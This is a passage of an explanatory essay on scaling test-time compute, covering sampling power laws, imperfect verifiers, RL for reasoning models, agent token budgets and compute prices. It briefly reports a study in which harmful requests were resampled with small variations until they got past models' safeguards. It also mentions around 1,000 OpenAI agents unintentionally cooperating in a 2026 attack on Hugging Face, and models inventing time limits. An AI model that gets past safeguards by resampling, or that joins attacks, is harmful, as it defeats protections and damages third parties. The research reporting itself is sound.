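
$$\int_0^1 0.3\,p^{-0.7}(1-p)^k\,dp \;\approx\; 0.90\,k^{-0.3}$$

where the approximation holds for large $k$. The unsolved share is about 77% after one attempt, 22.5% after 100 and 6% after 10,000. Every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves it, which is a power law, even though no individual problem follows one.

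Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this holds in general. They used the negative logarithm of coverage, which nearly equals the unsolved share when that share is small. This logarithm falls as $k^{-b}$ for large $k$ if the density of success rates near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$ and, under mild conditions, only if it does. In the example above, $b$ is 0.3.

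They checked the explanation on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that an attacker had put to commercial and open models repeatedly, with small variations, until one got through. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, and in most cases the average across them followed a power law. The exception was Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Every request got past its safeguards within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

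Unlike the pretraining laws, this law has a known mechanism, which also explains when it will stop holding. If a benchmark contains no problem below some minimum success rate, the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. If the model can't solve some problems at all, coverage levels off below 100%. The exponent therefore depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model, and a developer can't assume it will be the same on another test.

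The mechanism also helps with forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues first estimated the spread of success rates and then calculated the curve from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their error was about a tenth that of the usual method, which fits a line to the curve.

### Early results with language models

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, which produced the mathematics data Schaeffer used. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, programming and formal proof. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from software projects, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

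Choosing the right answer was harder than generating it. Without an automatic check, the accuracy of answers selected by majority voting or reward models stopped improving after a few hundred samples, although coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) was still rising.

Snell, Lee and colleagues looked for better ways to use the same compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). They gave MATH problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared two approaches. In one, they searched through possible solutions with a verifier that scored each step, and in the other, the model revised its answer several times. The better approach depended on how hard the problem was for the model. By matching the approach to the difficulty, they got the accuracy of best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute.

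They also compared a small model given extra test-time compute with a larger model, keeping total compute equal. On problems the small model could sometimes solve, the extra compute let it beat a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, pretraining a larger model was the better use of compute. These results cover 2024 models on one kind of task, but the pattern fits the coverage formula, since extra attempts help little when $p$ is close to zero.

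### No method wins everywhere

Later work with newer models complicates this advice. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, six of them trained to reason at length. They used three sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They compared majority voting with beam search and two methods that use answer length. One of these, first finish search, starts several attempts in parallel and takes the answer that finishes first.

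No method was best for every model and dataset. The table gives some AIME 2024 scores, using either eight samples or a beam width of eight.

| Model | Beam search | Majority vote | First finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73% | 80% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 90% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 33% | 83% | 83% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's advantage from first finish search is a single problem. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss. Qwen3-32B's score halved when it took the first answer, although its average token use across the four datasets fell from about 90,000 per question to 3,900.

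Beam search did badly overall. Widening the beam used more compute, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. Agarwal and colleagues selected partial answers by the model's own probabilities, and a reasoning model can assign a high probability to fluent reasoning that doesn't lead to a correct answer. Their result therefore doesn't rule out beam search with a good verifier.

Agarwal's team recommends majority voting for every family of models when the compute budget is large. When the budget is small, their recommendation depends on the model. They conclude that the best strategy doesn't depend on a problem's difficulty, which seems to contradict Snell's result. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Snell's team used verifiers and a model that had learned to revise its answers, and Agarwal's team used neither.

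### Training a model that will make many attempts

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed model, but a developer who expects to sample repeatedly can choose to train a model of a different size. Running a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, so $k$ attempts take about $2Nk$ FLOPs for each token of an answer. With the same test-time budget, a model a tenth of the size can make ten times as many attempts.

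Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this choice to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

The new last term is the penalty for making only a finite number of attempts, and $L$ now measures error on a particular task. They fitted this formula, and another that predicts coverage directly, to models with between 5 and 901 million parameters. Under both formulas, the best choice is a much smaller model than Chinchilla's rule gives, trained on far more text.

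The team then trained such models to check this. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best model by Chinchilla's standard had 455 million parameters and about 21 training tokens per parameter. It scored 27.3% with the roughly two attempts that the test-time budget allowed. A model with 37 million parameters, trained with the same compute on some 3,100 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts within the same test-time budget and scored 49.9%. Smaller models trained on more tokens also did better on the other seven tasks, and they still did better on the three tasks for which the team then trained the models further.

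The result is convincing for small models on simple tasks. But several of the scores were very low, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of science questions. Nobody has shown that the recommended ratios hold for models a thousand times larger. A problem also counts as solved if any attempt is right, so a user who can't tell which attempt is right gets less from the extra samples than the formula predicts.

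Training can also raise a model's coverage, the chance that at least one of its attempts is right. Ordinary training keeps raising the probability of the right answer even on problems that the model would almost certainly solve within 64 attempts. Ousherovitch and Tewari gave those problems less weight. For 64 attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time gets a weight of practically zero, and one that it solves 1% of the time gets 0.72. On MATH, coverage after 64 attempts rose from 59.8% to 67.6%, while accuracy on a single attempt fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so the gain in coverage is better established than the loss in accuracy. If the loss is real, optimising a model for many attempts makes it slightly worse for users who want one quick answer.

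How much training compute these methods can save depends mostly on how hard it is to check answers. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that when answers are easy to check, using a million times the compute per answer could replace a thousand times the training compute, though they had seen this only in programming problems and formal mathematics. When answers are hard to check, they found that about 28 times the compute per answer could replace ten times the training compute, and that adding more could not replace any further training. Even when answers are easy to check, the trade saves compute overall only if the model answers few questions, since every answer needs the extra attempts.

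Extra test-time compute also helps only if the model is already capable. Noam Brown told Latent Space that more thinking would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, just as a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess by thinking for a thousand years. He also said that thinking hardly helps even a strong model with some questions, such as somebody's date of birth. If the date isn't stored in the model's parameters and the model can't search the web, it can only make an educated guess.

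### When the verifier is wrong

A developer with a perfect verifier can keep sampling until an answer passes, so accuracy equals coverage. In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Ströbl, Kapoor and Narayanan analyzed imperfect verifiers, focusing mainly on false positives, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Suppose each attempt at a programming problem gives a correct program with probability $p$ and a wrong program that passes the tests with probability $q$. Suppose also that correct programs always pass. If the developer takes the first program that passes, it is correct with probability

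$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this expression. More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but don't make the accepted program more trustworthy.

Over a mixed set of problems, accepted programs become less likely to be correct as the number of attempts grows. The model solves the easy problems early, so most of the programs that pass later are for hard problems, where the model may be more likely to write a wrong program that passes by luck than a correct one. In the following invented example, half of 1,000 problems are easy ($p = 0.5$, $q = 0.05$) and half are hard ($p = 0.01$, $q = 0.03$).

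| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | No program | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 40 | 705 | 215 |
| 5 | 469 | 114 | 417 | 355 |
| 10 | 496 | 171 | 333 | 325 |
| 50 | 563 | 372 | 65 | 191 |

The number of correct programs never exceeds 580, however many attempts the developer pays for, so a stronger model that gets 60% right on its first attempt would always beat this one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after five attempts.

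Ströbl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models on HumanEval and MBPP, two similar benchmarks whose tests miss some errors. Models that were less accurate on a single attempt produced more false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the tests, so no amount of resampling could make a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. When they counted a false positive as worse than no program, which is realistic for software that people will use, performance could start to fall after about ten attempts or fewer.

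This is a serious objection to using coverage to forecast what users will get. It is a weaker objection to repeated sampling in general, because the ceiling depends on $q$, which a developer can lower by writing better tests. The opposite error, rejecting a correct program, does less damage. If the tests reject correct programs at random, the search only takes longer.

Outside games, fairly few tasks have reliable verifiers. A proof checker comes closest to perfect because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Program tests are easy to run and useful but incomplete. Researchers can measure coverage in ordinary mathematics because benchmarks have answer keys, but a user with a new problem doesn't have one. Some answers take a long time to check. Brown gives the example of a drug meant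 to extend human life, which would need a trial lasting many years. For an essay, a legal argument or a business plan, the verifier is a person or another model, and a confident wrong answer can persuade either of them.

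## Training models to think longer, and how far that extends

Developers can use a program that checks answers to train a model as well as to choose among its finished attempts. During training, the program scores the model's attempts, and developers adjust the parameters to make the successful kind more likely. Since late 2024 they have used this method, a form of reinforcement learning (RL), to train language models to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before the answer.

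### Learning from scored attempts

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. In each round, a model with 8 billion parameters writes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, and a program scores the final answers.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The algorithm divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, 0.43, which gives 1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. It then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers. A cap limits the size of each update. The updated model generates the next batch of attempts,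 and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

A single correct attempt out of 16 gets a weight of 3.87, so rare successes have the largest effect. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore works only on problems the model already solves some of the time, and pretraining largely determines which problems those are.

Chains of thought can grow even when training doesn't reward length. Suppose a model occasionally stops to check a result, and it gets 40% of problems right when it does and 25% when it doesn't. Attempts with checks will be over-represented among the successes, so the algorithm makes checking more likely. The same happens with trying a second approach or going back to an earlier step, and all of these habits take extra tokens.

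Without a limit, chains of thought can get so long that training becomes slow and unstable. Khatri and colleagues cap thinking at 12,288 tokens by inserting a message that time is up. The model then has up to 2,048 tokens to write its solution.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against RL compute and the other against test-time compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. Accuracy rises roughly in a straight line on each chart, so each tenfold increase in compute added a similar number of percentage points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reprints both charts.

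The axes had no absolute amounts. Readers could see that compute had grown about a hundredfold, but not from what to what. They couldn't work out what a question cost at the top of the chart, how the RL run compared with pretraining, or where the lines would start to bend.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had test results similar to o1's, and published its training method. This confirmed publicly that RL on checkable tasks could produce a model like o1. The RL also took surprisingly little compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for R1-Zero, an early version, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

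Estimates in FLOPs are less certain. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which reports an analysis by Epoch AI, gives about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for R1. It also gives roughly $10^{23}$ for a reasoning run at Nvidia that took 140,000 GPU-hours on a chip with similar arithmetic speed. At the same number of FLOPs per GPU-hour, R1-Zero's RL would have used only $0.7 \times 10^{23}$. R1 had some training that R1-Zero didn't, but probably not enough to explain an eightfold gap.

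### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues supplied the kind of measurement that OpenAI's charts lacked, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They held the model and the training problems fixed, and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 problems set aside from the same collection. An S-curve fitted the results more reliably than a power law did:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

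Here $R$ is the pass rate after RL compute $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, $B$ was about 2 for the team's final recipe, ScaleRL. The table shows what this value of $B$ implies.

| RL compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | Share of the possible gain |
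|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

The middle of this curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line like o1's could still level off at a higher point.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended the curve to 100,000. For a much larger mixture-of-experts model, they extended the curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. In both cases the later measurements fell close to the curve.

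So RL does have the kind of falsifiable scaling law that Marcus asked for. But this test was much easier than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. It extrapolated a single run two- or threefold, whereas OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A curve that is levelling off is also easier to extrapolate than one that is still climbing. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work laws that cover pretraining compute, model size and the amount of RL data. For now, a developer has to start an RL run before it can forecast its result.

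The ceiling also depends on the model and the training recipe. In one early experiment, the team raised it from 52% to 61% just by calculating the network's final layer with 32-bit numbers. The software that generates the model's attempts and the software that updates the model from them round numbers slightly differently, and those mismatches had been distorting the updates. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches. The mixture-of-experts model passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

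Some recipes that did well in short runs had lower performance ceilings, so choosing a recipe by its early results can be a mistake. Once the team had combined its best settings, though, undoing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling and mostly made training less efficient.

### How much RL compute buys

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from RL compute and test-time compute. On o1's chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. A later chart, which includes o1's successor o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase. In the web version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the RL compute. Straight lines through his figures give about 4,300 and 7,400 times, so he has rounded up,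 but not enough to affect the argument. He estimates that the same gain takes only 100 times the test-time compute, which makes the RL line half as steep on a logarithmic axis.

o1's line is also far less steep than ScaleRL's curve. If it is the middle of an S-curve between 0 and 100%, then $B$ is about 0.3, compared with 2 for ScaleRL. ScaleRL's curve follows one run on one set of problems towards a fairly low ceiling, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the points on o1's charts. Applying either exponent to another model would be a mistake.

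Ord's main claim is that RL gave such large gains because it started from almost nothing. The Decoder's figures support this. Reasoning runs in early 2025 typically took $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOPs, while the largest training runs had passed $10^{26}$. OpenAI said it had trained o3 with ten times o1's reasoning compute, four months after o1 came out. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it could close this 100- to 1,000-fold gap in 6 to 15 months. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch estimated was growing about fourfold a year. Another 10,000-fold increase would take more than six years at that rate, instead of 12 to 20 months. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from models using more tokens per question.

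RL also compares badly with pretraining in how much a model can learn from each token. Pretraining gives the model an error to learn from at every token. In Khatri's setup, an attempt of up to 14,336 tokens receives a single score, so useful and mistaken steps get the same credit or blame. Pretraining also improves predictions for all kinds of text, whereas RL needs tasks that can be scored. The difference is hard to quantify because the pretraining laws predict loss, while OpenAI's charts show accuracy on one competition.

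There are reasonable replies to Ord's argument. RL makes long thinking useful, so some of the gain he credits to test-time compute depends on RL. (He accepts that the two are linked and doesn't expect developers to give up RL.) His 10,000-fold figure also describes one company's early methods, which developers have every reason to improve. Khatri's results make such improvement look realistic, since a change in precision that took little compute raised a ceiling by nine points. Finally, a further thousandfold increase might let models complete much longer tasks, which a score on short competition problems wouldn't reflect, though nobody has measured whether it does. I read Ord's slope as a fair description of o1 and o3 on one test, and his forecast as what follows if methods stop improving.

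In late 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models on a small set of held-out text, which bears on how much RL contributed to their progress. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. That fits a pause in pretraining while RL supplied the gains, followed by a period in which both contributed. The evidence is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens along the way, and Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

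### When longer thinking goes with worse answers

Even a model trained to reason doesn't always benefit from a longer chain of thought. Agarwal and colleagues split each model's attempts at the median length and compared the two halves, using only problems for which the model produced both short and long attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that were correct for five of their eight models.

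| Model | Easy problems, short | Easy problems, long | Hard problems, short | Hard problems, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |

On easy problems, short attempts did better for every model. On hard ones, long attempts did much better for Qwen3-32B and slightly better for GPT-OSS-120B, but worse for R1.

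These figures don't prove that the extra thinking caused the mistakes. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to keep writing, so mistakes can also cause the extra length. Agarwal and colleagues also cite experiments by Gema and others in which longer reasoning reinforced errors on artificial tasks, such as counting with distracting details in the question.

They attribute the difference between models to the RL algorithm. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which averages each attempt's contribution over its tokens. Each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one, so the algorithm does less to discourage long failures. Qwen3's developers used an algorithm that stays stable over long chains. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. R1-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, counts among the models that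 benefit from length on hard problems, but only by 34% to 33%.

### Beyond the compute used in training

A model trained with RL to think for up to 100,000 tokens may or may not make good use of a million. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, James Tillman (2026) distinguishes these cases. In one, extra compute helps only up to about the amount the model used per task in training. In the other, which he calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps improving well beyond that amount.

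He sets the boundary, $N$, so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than $N$ each. Taking the single largest task instead would let one outlier move the boundary, although a model learns little from one task. He then describes extrapolation by two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain beyond $N$ with the gain that the earlier trend predicts:

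$$p = \frac{\text{performance at } F - f(N)}{f(F) - f(N)}$$

where $F$ is the compute used and $f$ is a curve fitted to results below $N$.

Suppose $N$ is 100,000 tokens, a model scores 40% with that many tokens, and its score had been rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. The trend predicts 60% at 10 million tokens. If the model scores 50% instead, the slope is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean that the old trend continued, and a slope of 0 would mean that the extra tokens didn't raise the score. If the model's score never rises above 50% with more tokens, the ceiling is 100 times $N$.

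Both numbers depend on $N$, which the leading companies keep secret. If the developer had trained the model on tasks of a million tokens, the same scores would give a ceiling of only 10.

Game programs have extrapolated in this way for years. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had about 0.4 seconds per move in training and about a minute in a tournament, or 150 times as long. Tillman estimates that training it to the same strength without extrapolation would have taken 10 to 50 times the compute. The saving could be similar for language models. Without extrapolation, a company that wants to spend $10^{24}$ FLOPs on one important problem would have to train on many problems, spending that much compute on each.

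The clearest evidence that language models can do this comes from academic experiments, which Tillman reviews in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari and others trained a small model in two ways. With the standard method, the model could write up to 24,000 tokens in one stretch. With Delethink, it wrote 8,000 tokens, the software deleted all but the last 4,000, and the model carried on, for up to five rounds. On AIME 2025, the standard model levelled off at about 30%, near its training limit. The Delethink model reached about 35% at 128,000 tokens, more than five times the limit, and was still improving.

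The likely reason is that a model using Delethink sees only a short stretch of text at a time, as it did in training, however long it has been working. A related method, Reasoning Cache, has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Its developers trained with up to 16,000 tokens and still saw gains at around 500,000, some 30 times as many. The largest extrapolations came from methods that delete or summarise text, though another team extrapolated 2.5-fold without doing either.

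### When companies learned to do it

Tillman thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI achieved substantial extrapolation only around the end of 2025, through compaction, in which a model condenses its earlier work to make room for more. He admits that the evidence is circumstantial.

Some of the evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and 4.5 tended to invent time limits. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, worked through tens of compactions, and its copy of one program was still improving when it used up its budget of a billion tokens. Ord's analysis of British government test data suggests a similar difference between models. To match the improvement a person gets from thinking ten times as long, Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens and Opus 4.6 about 46 times as many, though the error bars are large.

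The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. In November 2025 it advertised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work through compaction, and in the British data the model used extra tokens much more efficiently. But METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that compaction didn't lengthen the tasks this model could do.

All of this could have happened without extrapolation. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.6 on much longer tasks, in which case $N$ rose and the model stayed within it, and an outsider would see the same results. The academic experiments show that small models can extrapolate on mathematics, but it is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that leading companies mastered extrapolation in late 2025.

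### Agents and their token budgets

Agents use far more tokens than a model answering one question, because they run programs, read the results and try again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much the extra tokens help. It ran agents on seven benchmarks with different token budgets, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

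| Tasks | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Success up about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Success up about 22% by 5 million tokens |
| Cybersecurity | About 8% of tasks solved only with more than 10 million tokens |
| Medical questions | No further gain beyond the standard budget |

The newest models kept improving at cybersecurity tasks beyond 100 million tokens. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and very little when feedback is missing or late. Similarly, the gains from repeated attempts depended on having a reliable verifier.

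AISI also found a power law between the time a human expert needs for a task and the tokens an agent uses on it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Those round numbers imply that a task ten times as long needs roughly 50 to 75 times as many tokens, which is close to Ord's figure for Opus 4.6.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two causes of rising costs: models take on larger tasks, or they use more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. AISI's figures on token use suggest that both happen together. At the bottom of each range, and counting a week as 40 hours, an agent uses about 1,000 tokens per minute of human work on a one-minute task, 17,000 on a one-hour task and 420,000 on a one-week task.

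Some of that growth may come from rereading. In the MirrorCode run, the model wrote only about 2 million of the billion tokens, and the rest was presumably text it read, much of it more than once. If an agent rereads everything so far at each step, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the number of steps. Managing the agent's context better could then save a great deal of compute without changing the model.

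A curve of performance against tokens therefore describes both a model and its harness, the software that connects the model to its task. The same model could have a different curve with a different harness.

### Groups of agents

Huang's proposed fourth law concerns the number of agents, which AISI's budgets don't measure. Establishing such a law would require a curve of results on the same tasks with one agent, ten, a hundred and so on. It would also require a comparison with a single agent given the same total number of tokens, to separate the benefit of working in a group from the benefit of more compute. Neither Nvidia's account nor Tillman's includes such a curve.

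Tillman offers examples instead. About 1,000 OpenAI agents cooperated, without anyone intending it, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI used around 10,000 in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. He guesses that OpenAI trained with groups of only 10 to 100. If so, these groups were 10 to 1,000 times as large as those used in training. But the fact that a group of a given size can work together is weak evidence of how much each additional agent contributes. According to Tillman, Noam Brown attributes little of the Navier–Stokes group's success to its size.

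Tillman also argues that groups should extrapolate better than single agents, a sensible hypothesis that still needs testing. If each agent communicates with only a few others, its situation is much the same in a group of 100 as in a group of 10,000, just as a Delethink model processes only a short stretch of text at a time, however long it has been working.

The more practical advantage of a group is speed. Many agents can work at once, which helps when someone wants an answer this week and a single agent would need months. As with processor cores, the gain depends on how much of the work can be divided.

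## What the extra compute costs and who can supply it

Longer training, longer chains of thought and larger groups of agents all need more compute. Developers can get it by buying faster chips, or more of them, or by running them for longer. They can also find algorithms that reach the same result with fewer calculations. These sources grow at very different rates, and some can't keep growing as fast as they have.

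### Where training compute comes from

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. Specialised chips helped, but most of the growth came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it could last several more years because the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

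The 2018 trend in training compute did not continue. Carey warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018) that such growth would soon become unaffordable. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, compute in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas at the old pace it would have doubled about ten times. If the 2018 trend had continued until xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, compute would have grown about 170-million-fold since AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, only about 3,300 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

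More recent growth has been fast, though slower than OpenAI's trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates it at fivefold a year for leading language models, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. That range includes the fourfold rate Epoch gave in 2025.

Better chips account for part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year (range 36% to 66%). Nvidia's GB300, for example, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 3.4 a year for spending on more chips and longer runs. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth and spending for the rest.

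Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several estimates of how quickly this happens. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about threefold. The numbers are close, but Gundlach's and Epoch's don't confirm each other, because Gundlach's is about the cost of running models and Epoch's is about training them.

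The table combines Epoch's rates for training.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More performance per dollar of chips | 1.5 | 15% |
| More spending on chips and longer runs | 3.4 | 46% |
| More efficient algorithms | 2.8 | 39% |
| Together | 14 | 100% |

Longer runs help only up to a point. A developer with a fixed monthly budget and a deadline can gain months of computation by starting earlier, but must then use older chips and algorithms, which together improve 4.2-fold a year at the rates above. If the developer can't upgrade partway through, the best length for the run is about eight months. A three-month run does about two thirds as much useful work as an eight-month run, and a two-year run does less than half as much.

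The supply of chips sets another limit. According to Epoch's figures, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold. If the stock of chips grows at the same rate as sales, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power doubles every year. A share that started at 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years.

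### Paying once and paying on every task

Developers pay for training once but for thinking on every task, so the cheaper way to improve a model depends on how much people use it. Suppose a developer can get the same improvement by spending another $900 million on training or another 9 cents per task on thinking. Thinking is cheaper if the model does fewer than 10 billion tasks. So paying for more thinking makes sense for someone with one valuable problem, while a company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to spend more on training.

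Paying per task also changes who gets the best results. Ord noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI was introducing a subscription costing ten times as much as its existing one. He expected companies to add more such tiers as they scaled up inference, and access to AI to become more unequal.

Cheaper compute can offset the diminishing returns to thinking, but how much depends on how fast prices fall. Suppose $1 buys enough thinking for 40% accuracy on some task, and each tenfold increase in thinking adds 10 percentage points. Reaching 60% then takes 100 times as much thinking and costs $100. The table shows what happens if the price of compute falls tenfold or threefold a year, with no other improvement.

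| Year | Tenfold fall: accuracy for $1 | Tenfold fall: cost of 60% | Threefold fall: accuracy for $1 | Threefold fall: cost of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $100 | 40% | $100 |
| 1 | 50% | $10 | 45% | $33 |
| 2 | 60% | $1 | 50% | $11 |
| 4 | 80% | $0.01 | 59% | $1.23 |

If the price falls tenfold each year, the same money buys a gain of 10 points a year, and if it falls threefold, the gain is just under 5. If the price fell only as fast as chips improve, which Epoch puts at 49% more performance per dollar each year, the gain would be 1.7 points a year. With a threefold annual fall in price, a customer who wanted 10 points a year would have to spend 3.3 times as much on each task as the year before.

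### What has happened to prices

METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model gets for a given amount of spending from the spending it needs to reach a given score. Studies of AI prices also hold different things constant, and their results vary enormously.

| Price | What stays constant | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | The model | Zhu | Falls 7% |
| Per token, across the whole market | Estimated capability | Zhu | Falls about 40% |
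| Per token, cheapest model | Benchmark score | Epoch AI | Falls 9- to 900-fold |
| Per benchmark run, best-value models | Benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Per benchmark run, record-setting models | Nothing | Gundlach and colleagues | Rises 3- to 18-fold |
| Per completed task | Estimated capability | Zhu | No clear trend |

Epoch AI's range is so wide because the rate depends on the score it chooses as the threshold. Its summary for April 2023 to March 2025 reported falls of more than tenfold in the price per token at equal performance. But the cost of an answer also depends on the number of tokens. If a reasoning model costs half as much per token as an older model but uses ten times as many tokens, its answer costs five times as much.

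Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. For models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a mock version of AIME, it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but the interval included a rise in price.

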